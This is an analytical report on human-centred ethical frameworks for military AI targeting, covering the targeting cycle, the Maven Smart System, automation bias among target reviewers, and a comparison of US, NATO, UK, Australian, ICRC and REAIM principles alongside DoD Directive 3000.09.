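# Human-centred ethical frameworks for military AI: automation bias, accountability for targeting, and enforcement at speed

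## Targeting with AI, and why people defer to machines

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and matching a weapon to it. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Over the past ten years they have added artificial intelligence software that picks out vehicles and buildings in drone video, combines reports from many sensors and proposes targets in order of importance. A person usually still decides whether to attack. The ethical frameworks that armed forces have adopted for AI rely heavily on that person to judge what the machine proposes and answer for the result. But people tend to defer to machines, especially in a hurry. Psychologists call this automation bias, and how well a framework works depends a good deal on how strong the bias is among the people who review targets.

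### From objective to strike

The United States publishes its targeting procedure in some detail, and its NATO allies follow a similar one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the work into six phases, which staff can carry out in a different order or at the same time. In an invented example, drones keep hitting a port, and a building on the edge of a nearby town may be the workshop where the enemy assembles them.

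The commander first sets the objective, here an end to the drone raids, along with priorities, criteria for identifying targets and rules on who may approve them. AI has a small part in this. Language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and draft courses of action, according to a former official's account in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide to the US military's main targeting platform by the Washington think tank CSIS.

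In target development, the next step, analysts study how the enemy's drone supply works and look for the parts that matter most. A proposal to consider the workshop for attack is called a target nomination, and staff open an electronic folder for it. AI has probably changed this step more than any other. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video and satellite images. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Intelligence agencies may then vet a nomination by checking the evidence that the building is a workshop. This vetting is optional under the 2018 doctrine. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that staff could easily mistake for something else or that may also have a civilian use, because vetting every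 target would overwhelm the agencies.

The next step is the legal and collateral review. A board validates the target by deciding whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may fire. A military lawyer advises. Staff check the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools, and estimate the likely harm to civilians.

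Palantir, the company behind the US platform, sells a tool for this step. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how it searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The users choose the radius, the number of checks and the data sets, which always include the no-strike list. Optional AI tools look for further signs of civilians in photographs, video and aid workers' reports, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects each one. This could well protect people whom a fixed list misses. The evidence so far is mostly the company's own account of a demonstration, though, with no error rates. A search also finds only what somebody has recorded, and no-strike data can be out of date. (Outdated records are the likeliest explanation so far for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.)

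Before a target is approved, planners work out which weapon would be effective against it. Software now proposes aircraft or launchers and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The target joins a prioritised list, and the joint force commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves all or part of the list. Orders then go to the units. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* also makes those units responsible for checking that the information they receive is accurate, including coordinates and collateral concerns.

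After the strike, analysts assess whether it had the intended effect and whether to attack again. Klare reports that the AI system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. This speed helps against an enemy who repairs things quickly, but it can also carry an early mistake into the next list. For example, if a building was wrongly identified as a workshop, a report of "workshop destroyed" repeats the error.

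All this describes deliberate targeting, where staff know of a target early enough to put it in the plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for that, such as a lorry leaving the workshop with drones on board. The same law applies, but the people applying it may have minutes rather than days.

### Three rules for the reviewer

Anyone reviewing a target, however quickly, has to apply three rules of war set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts these rules as binding.

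- **Distinction:** attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Is the building a drone workshop, or does somebody repair tractors there?
- **Precautions:** take feasible care to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Another look at the building, a smaller bomb or a strike at night might all count.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

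Software can help with each, by showing that lorries come and go or estimating how many people sleep next door. It cannot settle whether the harm would be "excessive", because the law gives no formula for weighing a family's lives against a week without drone raids. The law leaves that judgment to a reasonable commander acting on the information available at the time. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI may push commanders to treat the question as a calculation. She sees a precedent in the casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. The value determines who decides, but it can easily start to look like the number of civilian deaths permitted.

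### The Maven Smart System

Much of the AI in the steps above belongs to one American platform. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage with computer vision, because analysts had no time to watch it all. Google took part but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took its place, and its Maven Smart System is now the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting.

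Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Some of what it displays comes from other AI systems, including models at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) that have generated millions of data labels, as NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes.

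The output appears on a single map, where a yellow box marks a possible target. The user can select it, compare the aircraft or launchers that could strike it, send the order and watch the result, all without changing systems. Language models, added in late 2024, let users ask questions in ordinary English and search for patterns across thousands of detections. The first of these models was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon barred Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and turned to other suppliers.

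Use of Maven has grown with the war in Iran. Officials told a conference that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). They also credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

A serious argument for using AI in targeting is that it could give analysts far more time to think. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Whether AI gives them that time depends on whether commanders use the hours saved to check each target or to strike more of them. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its figures measure speed and staffing. It reports that in Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about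 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If the output is comparable, each person in the new cell is responsible for roughly a hundred times as much of it.

### Decision support, autonomy and the loop

Maven is a decision-support system, software that gathers, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Both could use the same image-recognition model. They differ in what has to happen between recognising a target and firing at it, and in practice the difference can be slight. Loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to hit, usually need a person's approval to attack. Yet *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some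 that attack without approval in the last stage of flight.

Military writers often describe the human's position by reference to a decision loop:

- **In the loop:** the system cannot attack until a person authorises it, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list.
- **On the loop:** the system can detect targets and fire by itself while a person supervises, perhaps with only a short time to veto.
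- **Out of the loop** (or off it): the system finds, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight.

US officials say Maven keeps a person in the loop, which many people find reassuring. United Nations talks that began in 2013 have dealt only with autonomous weapons, and Dorsey thinks this has helped decision support pass as harmless, on the assumption that a human will correct the machine's errors. Bode also doubts that assumption. A person at the end of the process may give the appearance of control but have little effect on what happens. Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's place in the process, not whether they have the time, information and inclination to disagree.

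### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to check a machine's output too little, and so to accept its errors or miss what it did not flag. Both mistakes could occur in the review of the suspected workshop.

An error of commission means acting on a machine's wrong recommendation. Suppose the system labels a food bank as a drone workshop because vans bring crates to it every morning. The latest image shows washing on the roof and a queue of people at the door. The reviewer sees this but assumes the software has already taken it into account, and approves the strike.

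An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. This time the building really is a workshop, but a clinic moved in next door last month and the collateral search misses it. The target folder contains an aid agency's letter about the move, but the reviewer never opens it because no warning appears on the screen.

People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is better than their own judgment. For example, the system warns that a lorry leaving the workshop is probably a school bus, and its record on this task is better than the analyst's. The analyst remembers a false alarm from the week before, overrides the warning and recommends a strike. Telling reviewers to distrust the machine therefore doesn't solve the problem. They need to match their trust to how reliable the machine is on each task, which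 is much harder.

### Why reviewers might defer

Psychologists have proposed several causes for automation bias, and more than one may affect the same person. The simplest is that people habitually avoid mental effort, and a ready-made answer makes this easy. Checking a nomination means opening images, comparing dates and perhaps ringing another office, whereas accepting it takes a click.

Reviewers also have limited attention. A reviewer may be following several video feeds, a chat channel and a radio at once, and is most likely to stop watching the source that rarely goes wrong. Bode notes that engineers have long known about such lapses, which tend to appear when designers hand a task to a machine and leave a person to supervise.

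Past success also makes reviewers more likely to defer to a system. If its last hundred target nominations held up, carefully checking the next one feels like a waste of time, and judging by that record it probably would be. Learning to trust a system this way is reasonable, but it fails when conditions change without the reviewer noticing, such as when a system with a good record on desert airfields starts nominating buildings in a crowded town.

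Responsibility is also spread across everyone who handles a target. This may include an analyst, a board, a lawyer, a commander and a strike unit, and each can assume that someone else, or the software, did the hard checking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff seem aware of this danger among people, since they specify that vetting by intelligence agencies does not reduce or share in the risk of a strike.

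Time pressure should make most of this worse. Bode, drawing on the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, writes that deference increases under the kind of pressure and stress typical of war. A heavy workload lets errors through even without stress. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer works a ten-hour shift, a proper check takes eight minutes and catches every error, and one target nomination in twenty is wrong. With 60 nominations, the reviewer can check them all in eight hours and catch all three errors. With 120, the same reviewer, working just as conscientiously, has time to check only 75. The other 45 are approved unchecked, and on average two or three of them are wrong.

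Automation bias is the basic difficulty for frameworks that rely on human judgment as the safeguard. A wrong target gets through when the machine errs and the reviewer misses the error. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the reviewer misses one error in ten, wrong approvals come to 0.5 per cent of nominations. That calculation assumes the reviewer judges independently of the machine, but with automation bias the recommendation itself makes the error harder to see. If the reviewer, tired and used to agreeing, misses six errors in ten, wrong approvals rise sixfold to 3 per cent, with the same software and procedure. The records would look alike in both cases, since a trained officer approved every target.

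## Choosing the principles

An armed force has to write down what it expects of people and machines before it can require human judgment in targeting. The United States adopted a list of principles in 2020. NATO, Britain and Australia have since written their own, and the Red Cross and several groups of governments have proposed texts for armed forces in general. Nearly all of these documents require that a person stay responsible, but they differ much more on what that person has to do, and only some mention automation bias.

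### The American principles and their relatives

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of an outside panel, the Defense Innovation Board. Their wording appears in *A Closer Look*, from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's AI office.

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
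- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in AI.
- **Traceable:** the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and auditors can examine its methods and data sources.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the department designs systems so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

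Only the first of these deals directly with the judgment of someone reviewing a target, and it leaves open how much judgment is appropriate. The board's draft was slightly stricter. It made human beings responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, according to ANSI (2019), the American standards institute. The adopted version leaves out "outcomes". The draft would have made it easier to hold an officer responsible for bombing a food bank after following every procedure. The difference may be small, though, since anyone responsible for using a system presumably answers for much of what follows.

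NATO adopted six principles in 2021 and took over much of the American wording, including "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It added a separate principle of lawfulness and a requirement that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Its principle of bias mitigation covers bias in data and software, especially against people of a particular gender or ethnicity. The American principle of equity also covers unintended bias in AI capabilities. Neither list has a principle aimed at users believing everything a targeting system shows them, which could happen even if the system had no such bias.

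Britain published its five principles in 2022, after 18 months of consultation with more than 100 experts. They are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) makes people accountable for "outcomes", a word missing from the American text, and forbids any deployment without clear lines of responsibility. The "duty holder", the official who carries the risk, should not accept that role unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control. The ministry comes close to describing automation bias when it warns that software that sorts and filters information for decision-makers may complicate human control, but it doesn't address whether they will check the software's output.

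British policy allows people to exercise control either by supervising a system in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance and letting it run. The ministry's example is a warship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to fire faster than any sailor could react. This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but it is much weaker for a strike on a suspected drone workshop, which will probably stay in place long enough for a person to review the decision.

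### What "human-centred" means

"Human-centred" can refer to how an AI system affects people or to who makes the decisions. Under Britain's principle of human-centricity, officials must assess a system's effects on people, whether they are service personnel, civilians or the targets of an attack. The principle doesn't address who makes the decisions. An unsupervised system could in theory do well on it by causing fewer civilian deaths than human crews, but it would fail the separate principle of responsibility.

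In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, uses "human-centred" to cover both the people whom AI may harm and the legal duties of the people using it. The laws of war are addressed to human beings, so whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and cannot pass this duty to software.

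The Red Cross was early to see that a human presence would not be enough. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) lists four things that can undermine human control:

- users may not know what state the system is in when they have to intervene;
- they may have too little time to intervene effectively;
- they may be prone to automation bias;
- they may feel that the system has taken over their responsibility, which the ICRC calls a moral buffer.

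The organisation suggested that armed forces may need to design systems to inform decisions at "human speed". This would be a demanding rule. The overworked reviewer described earlier had time to check only 75 of 120 nominations. To follow the rule, commanders would have to cap the list at 75 or bring in more reviewers. Either choice has military disadvantages, and the enemy's drones may keep flying in the meantime.

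By 2025 the ICRC was warning that a person who attacks based solely on a system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". It wants states to legally review decision-support systems that affect how forces use their weapons, a step that many governments reserve for the weapons themselves. The ICRC doesn't oppose such systems, and thinks they could help forces choose less destructive weapons or recognise civilians and protected emblems. Its *Frequently asked questions* still lists over-reliance among the risks of decision support.

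### Australia's workshop and its policy

Australia began with a method rather than a list of principles. In July and August 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra to work out how defence projects could deal with ethical risks. They posted proposals with evidence on an online platform and voted on one another's ideas. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan et al., 2020) groups the best-supported proposals under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It frames each of these as a question, such as "How is AI controlled?", because the participants found that existing lists of principles could contradict each other.

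The method covers both automation bias and mistrust of the system. It says designers should draw on psychology when they decide how much to automate, and that systems might report how confident they are in their advice. Devitt and colleagues are cautious about this last idea. They ask what an operator is supposed to do with a figure like "65 per cent confidence", and note that some explanations make users less sceptical and so increase automation bias.

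The main practical product is a set of three tools. A project team starts with a checklist, which includes explaining how the AI will work with its human operators. The team then fills in a risk matrix. If it were buying software that nominates drone workshops as targets, it might list "review of nominations at peak workload" as the activity and "tired reviewers approve wrong targets" as the risk. It would then have to add an action, perhaps an exercise with planted errors, along with a deadline, an outcome and the person responsible. For larger projects above a certain level of risk, the contractor would also write a legal and ethical assurance plan.

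This is far more concrete than anything in the American list, but it was never official policy. The evidence behind it is a structured discussion in which 56 people used the platform, and nobody tested whether the tools reduced errors.

The Australian Department of Defence later set official policy in *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). The policy's strongest feature is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for an AI system at each stage of its life. The department must document the handover when the system moves from purchase to service, and the officer stays accountable even after delegating the work. The policy gives capability managers, sponsors and design authorities as examples, so the officer may be far removed from decisions to approve targets. Other officials are accountable for their own contributions. The policy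 does not mention automation bias, which the workshop had discussed at some length. Officers must choose a suitable way for people to control each system and make sure that users have training in proportion to the risk. These measures could address automation bias if the officer considers it.

### Texts for many governments

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it. Much of it restates the American principles, but it adds that states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The United States therefore knew about the problem and was willing to endorse a remedy, even though its own five principles leave it out.

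Training is a sensible remedy, but it addresses only some of the causes. It should help an analyst who doesn't know that a system trained on desert airfields may fail in a crowded town. It will not give the reviewer with 120 nominations more time to check each one.

The Declaration has the same origins as the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the first of which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague in 2023. That summit produced a general Call to Action. The second, in Seoul in 2024, adopted a Blueprint for Action with principles that, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cover international law, meaningful human control and accountability. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was meant to put the principles into practice.

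The result, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), is the most detailed of the three on people. Decision-support systems should support human judgment, not replace it. Governments should consider training and fatigue when deciding how much to involve a person. Personnel should have time to become familiar with a system before using it in operations, and armed forces should keep audit trails and prepare for investigations. The document also invites industry to address problems of interface design. All these measures bear on automation bias, though the document does not use the term. Its main weakness is that the governments only "invite" others to take these steps, "as applicable".

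Even so, the text attracted less support than its predecessors. Around 60 countries, including the United States, had backed the Blueprint in Seoul. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña signed, and that the United States and China did not. Others joined afterwards, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states, including Britain, France, Ukraine and Pakistan but not Russia, India or Israel.

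The summits also led the Dutch government to set up an expert commission, the Global Commission (GC REAIM), in 2023. Bode and Dorsey, whose doubts about decision support came up earlier, were among its advisers. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), argues that developers must build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, and into the military institutions that will use it. It also proposes red lines on AI in nuclear decisions. The governments at A Coruña adopted the phrase "responsible by design" but said nothing about nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, finds that the governments left out three of the Commission's five core recommendations.

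### China and India

China has long said that weapons should remain under human control, including in a 2021 position paper on military AI. It signed the Call to Action in The Hague, but not the later summit texts. In papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has favoured a narrowly defined ban on systems that, among other features, nobody can stop once they have started and that kill indiscriminately. That ban would not cover decision-support software or a weapon with a working off switch.

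India is wary of new international rules. It regards a treaty on autonomous weapons as premature, voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on them in 2023, and has endorsed none of the summit texts. In 2024 its armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, with principles of reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. These principles mostly describe qualities of the machine and do not include human judgment over the use of force.

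### The frameworks compared

The table shows what each main text contains. The "remedy" column gives whatever in each text comes closest to a measure against automation bias, even if it has a wider purpose.

| Text | What the human must do | Automation bias named? | Closest remedy | Who is accountable | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles (2020), from JAIC | Exercise appropriate judgment and care | No | Appropriate understanding of the technology | Department personnel | Department policy |
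| NATO principles (2021) | Exercise appropriate judgment and care | No | Appropriate human-machine interaction | Humans, not further specified | Political commitment by allies |
| UK Ministry of Defence (2022) | Exercise judgment over outcomes, with control that varies by context | No | Training, and systems designed to be understood | Designated duty holders, with responsibility defined for each element | Ministry policy |
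| Devitt and colleagues (2020) | Varies; the project team must explain the operator's part | Yes | Attention to human factors, checklist and risk matrix | A responsible party for each risk | No |
| Australian Department of Defence (2025) | Exercise informed judgment and care | No | User training in proportion to risk | Accountable Officer, and each official for their own part | Department policy |
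| ICRC (2019 and 2025) | Judge the lawfulness of each attack | Yes | Decisions at human speed, using all information reasonably available | Those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks | No, but it rests on binding law |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Use appropriate care and make informed judgments in context | Yes | Training | A responsible human chain of command | No |
| REAIM (2026) | Exercise judgment that AI supports and does not replace | No | Training, attention to fatigue, interface design | States and individuals | No |

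A framework's remedy for automation bias is a better test than whether it names the problem, since a force could name it and do nothing. Each remedy implies a different view of why people defer to the system. Those who prescribe training assume that users don't know enough about the system, while the ICRC's emphasis on human speed responds to a lack of time. The Australian workshop focused more on what appears on the screen. Reviewers may well face all three problems at once, and no text in the table deals fully with them.

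### Values and procedures

The American, British and NATO texts mainly set values, meaning qualities that a force's use of AI should have, without specifying how to achieve them. Devitt and colleagues mainly prescribe procedures, meaning documents to complete and people to assign. The current Australian policy and the A Coruña text contain both, though the A Coruña procedures are only suggestions.

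The British ministry argues for starting with values because limits imposed on AI at the outset would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compares AI to electricity. Engineers planning a large system do not begin by debating whether electricity is safe. They decide what the system is for and deal with the hazards during design, manufacture and use. The comparison works well for physical safety but is less convincing for human judgment. A badly designed cable tends to fail in a test, whereas a reviewer who approves everything looks efficient until somebody investigates a strike.

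Procedures also have a weakness, because people can follow them without much thought. The team buying targeting software could write "reviewers will receive training" in its risk matrix and mark the item complete. A better entry would set a standard, for example that reviewers working at full speed must catch nine of every ten planted errors. The texts in the table call for testing the machine's reliability, but none sets a minimum performance for the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

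### Are the principles too vague?

Critics of AI ethics have long complained that its principles are so broad that an organisation can adopt them without changing anything. In targeting, the complaint would be that "appropriate levels of judgment" permits almost any level.

Suppose a commander gives reviewers 30 seconds for each target nomination. Under the American and NATO wording, the commander could argue that this was appropriate because the software had a good record and the enemy was launching drones every hour. An objector could argue the opposite, and the principle wouldn't settle the matter. The British text is slightly better because a duty holder had to be satisfied with the level of control, and an investigator could at least ask that person why they were. The ICRC's position is the clearest. If 30 seconds meant that reviewers relied on the system's output alone, they were not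 making the judgment the law requires.

The same lists are much firmer about machines. A system with no defined use, no means of audit and no way to switch it off would plainly breach the American principles. Britain also rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", although setting a weapon's limits in advance can count as involvement. The principles therefore exclude some systems, but they allow almost any amount of human checking, which matters most for automation bias.

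Defenders reply that principles are meant to be broad, because more specific rules come later. The American principles cover both combat and office work, and no single standard of review could suit both a payroll program and an air strike. Some evidence supports this reply. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) recounts how Britain's 2022 principles led to more detailed directives two years later, in JSP 936. NATO has set up a review board to help its members apply the principles. In its revised strategy, it keeps the original six principles and promises assessment templates and a network of test centres.

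Australia may be the best evidence that loosely worded international promises can lead to specific national rules. Its Department of Defence presents its current policy, which requires an identifiable official to answer for each system, as a way of carrying out the Political Declaration and the first two REAIM texts. If that is right, the promises helped to produce the requirement, but it is hard to know how much, because Australian officials had been working on the subject since 2018.

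Later rules can also omit earlier concerns. Automation bias was raised at the Canberra workshop but is missing from the official policy. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, which announced the 2020 principles, now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be outdated. The notice doesn't repeal the principles, but it is consistent with a January 2026 strategy that puts the speed of adoption first. Broad principles seem to guide later rules when someone in the organisation has the authority and the desire to write those rules, but they offer little protection against a leadership that wants something else.

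Vague wording also makes it easier for governments to agree. The A Coruña text contained only mild invitations, yet fewer governments signed it than the Seoul text, and presumably even fewer would have signed a limit on the number of targets per reviewer. This is a reason to have modest expectations of international texts, but it doesn't excuse an individual armed force from setting precise rules for its own staff.

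### What is legally binding

None of the international AI texts in the table creates new legal duties, so a government that ignores the A Coruña text breaks no law. The law of war already binds armed forces, whatever software they use, and an officer who attacks a building without taking feasible care to verify that it is a military target may violate it. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons and methods of warfare for legality under its Article 36.

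The UN General Assembly has begun to address military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked governments for their views. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) contains the Secretary-General's summary of the replies, which does not change any state's own position. The Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, in December 2025. The resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states, but they opened a process that includes every UN member, with a first informal meeting planned for Geneva in June 2026, according to GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026).

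Negotiations on autonomous weapons are older and more advanced. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. An expert group there was given until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement, which may or may not be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block the result.

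António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, asked states in 2023 to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they were still asking in August 2026, and that they pointed out that even arms manufacturers wanted clearer law. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and number of attacks, and allow them only in places without civilians. These limits are much more exact than any proposed for decision support. Such a treaty would not restrict most uses of a system like Maven, because a person formally decides on each attack.

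The United States and China addressed human control of AI when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. If the two governments do write it down, its effect will depend largely on what "involved" means, since even a reviewer who approves a target after two seconds is involved in the decision.

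## Defining what the human must do

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could cut work that used to take hours or even days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). His promise does not specify what a person must do before deciding. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An armed force that wants more than nominal approval has to write down what the reviewer must know and be able to do.

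### Control or judgment

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. It argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them has control only in a trivial sense. Control is usually considered meaningful when a person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome, and can be held accountable for it. Siebert and colleagues (2021) observe in *Meaningful human control* that researchers who agree on the need for human control often disagree about what makes it meaningful.

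The United States prefers a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its diplomats have argued at the UN talks that the word "control" can hide the real problem. A pilot can steer a bomb by hand to the wrong building. A homing missile that nobody can steer after launch may still be lawful if the person who fired it judged the situation well. This is a fair point about weapons, but judgment is harder to inspect than control. An investigator can find out whether a reviewer had a veto and two minutes to use it, but would struggle to find out how well the reviewer thought.

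The difference matters because allies work together. Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulations among them, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. Officers from different countries could therefore review the same target folder under different standards.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American standard comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Its central requirement concerns design. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment, so a weapon could meet the requirement even if its operators seldom took the opportunity. Other provisions are more definite:

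- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.
- The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.
- The armed services must certify that operators have had training in exercising judgment with that system.
- Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

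Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

None of this obliges a person to approve each attack. The standard calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. Someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports. Even specialists can read the directive as stricter than it is. An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, describes it as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. This misreading suggests that Human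 Rights Watch (2023) was reasonable to complain that the new version repeated the phrase about appropriate judgment without clarifying it.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "tanks of this model" does not, so an operator who gives that instruction has left the selection to the machine. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) matches the popular terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" to these categories. Roughly, a semi-autonomous weapon has a person in the loop, and an autonomous weapon that an operator supervises has one on the loop.

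### Does the directive cover decision support?

The directive is usually read as not covering decision-support software, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, conclude that it leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Like Dorsey, they think such software has wrongly escaped scrutiny because a human makes the decision.

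The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions such as identifying possible targets and pointing them out to an operator. A missile launcher with that software on board has to meet the standard, but a headquarters platform could do the same work for a hundred launchers without meeting it. A lawyer might argue that the platform is part of the weapon, since the Pentagon's dictionary includes related equipment in its definition of a "weapon system", but officials don't seem to apply the directive that way.

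CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) instead separates intelligence processing, target nomination and weapons, on the grounds that each has its own problems. Both approaches have merit, because software that nominates targets probably needs rules as strict as those for weapons, but many of the existing rules would not suit it. For example, a requirement to finish an attack within a certain area means little for a program that compiles a list of targets.

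Decision support is still subject to the law of war and the five American AI principles, but not to the directive's more detailed requirements for controls, training and testing.

The directive is due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year after that. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is the latest available. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not specify how much human judgment the new version should require. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pentagon head Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update. He asked what would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders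 and operators to exercise judgment.

Congress has considered closing the gap. A House committee's draft of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to AI for mission planning and target selection. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". In the Senate, Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July that it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the proposals.

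### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from one person's mind to a system of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

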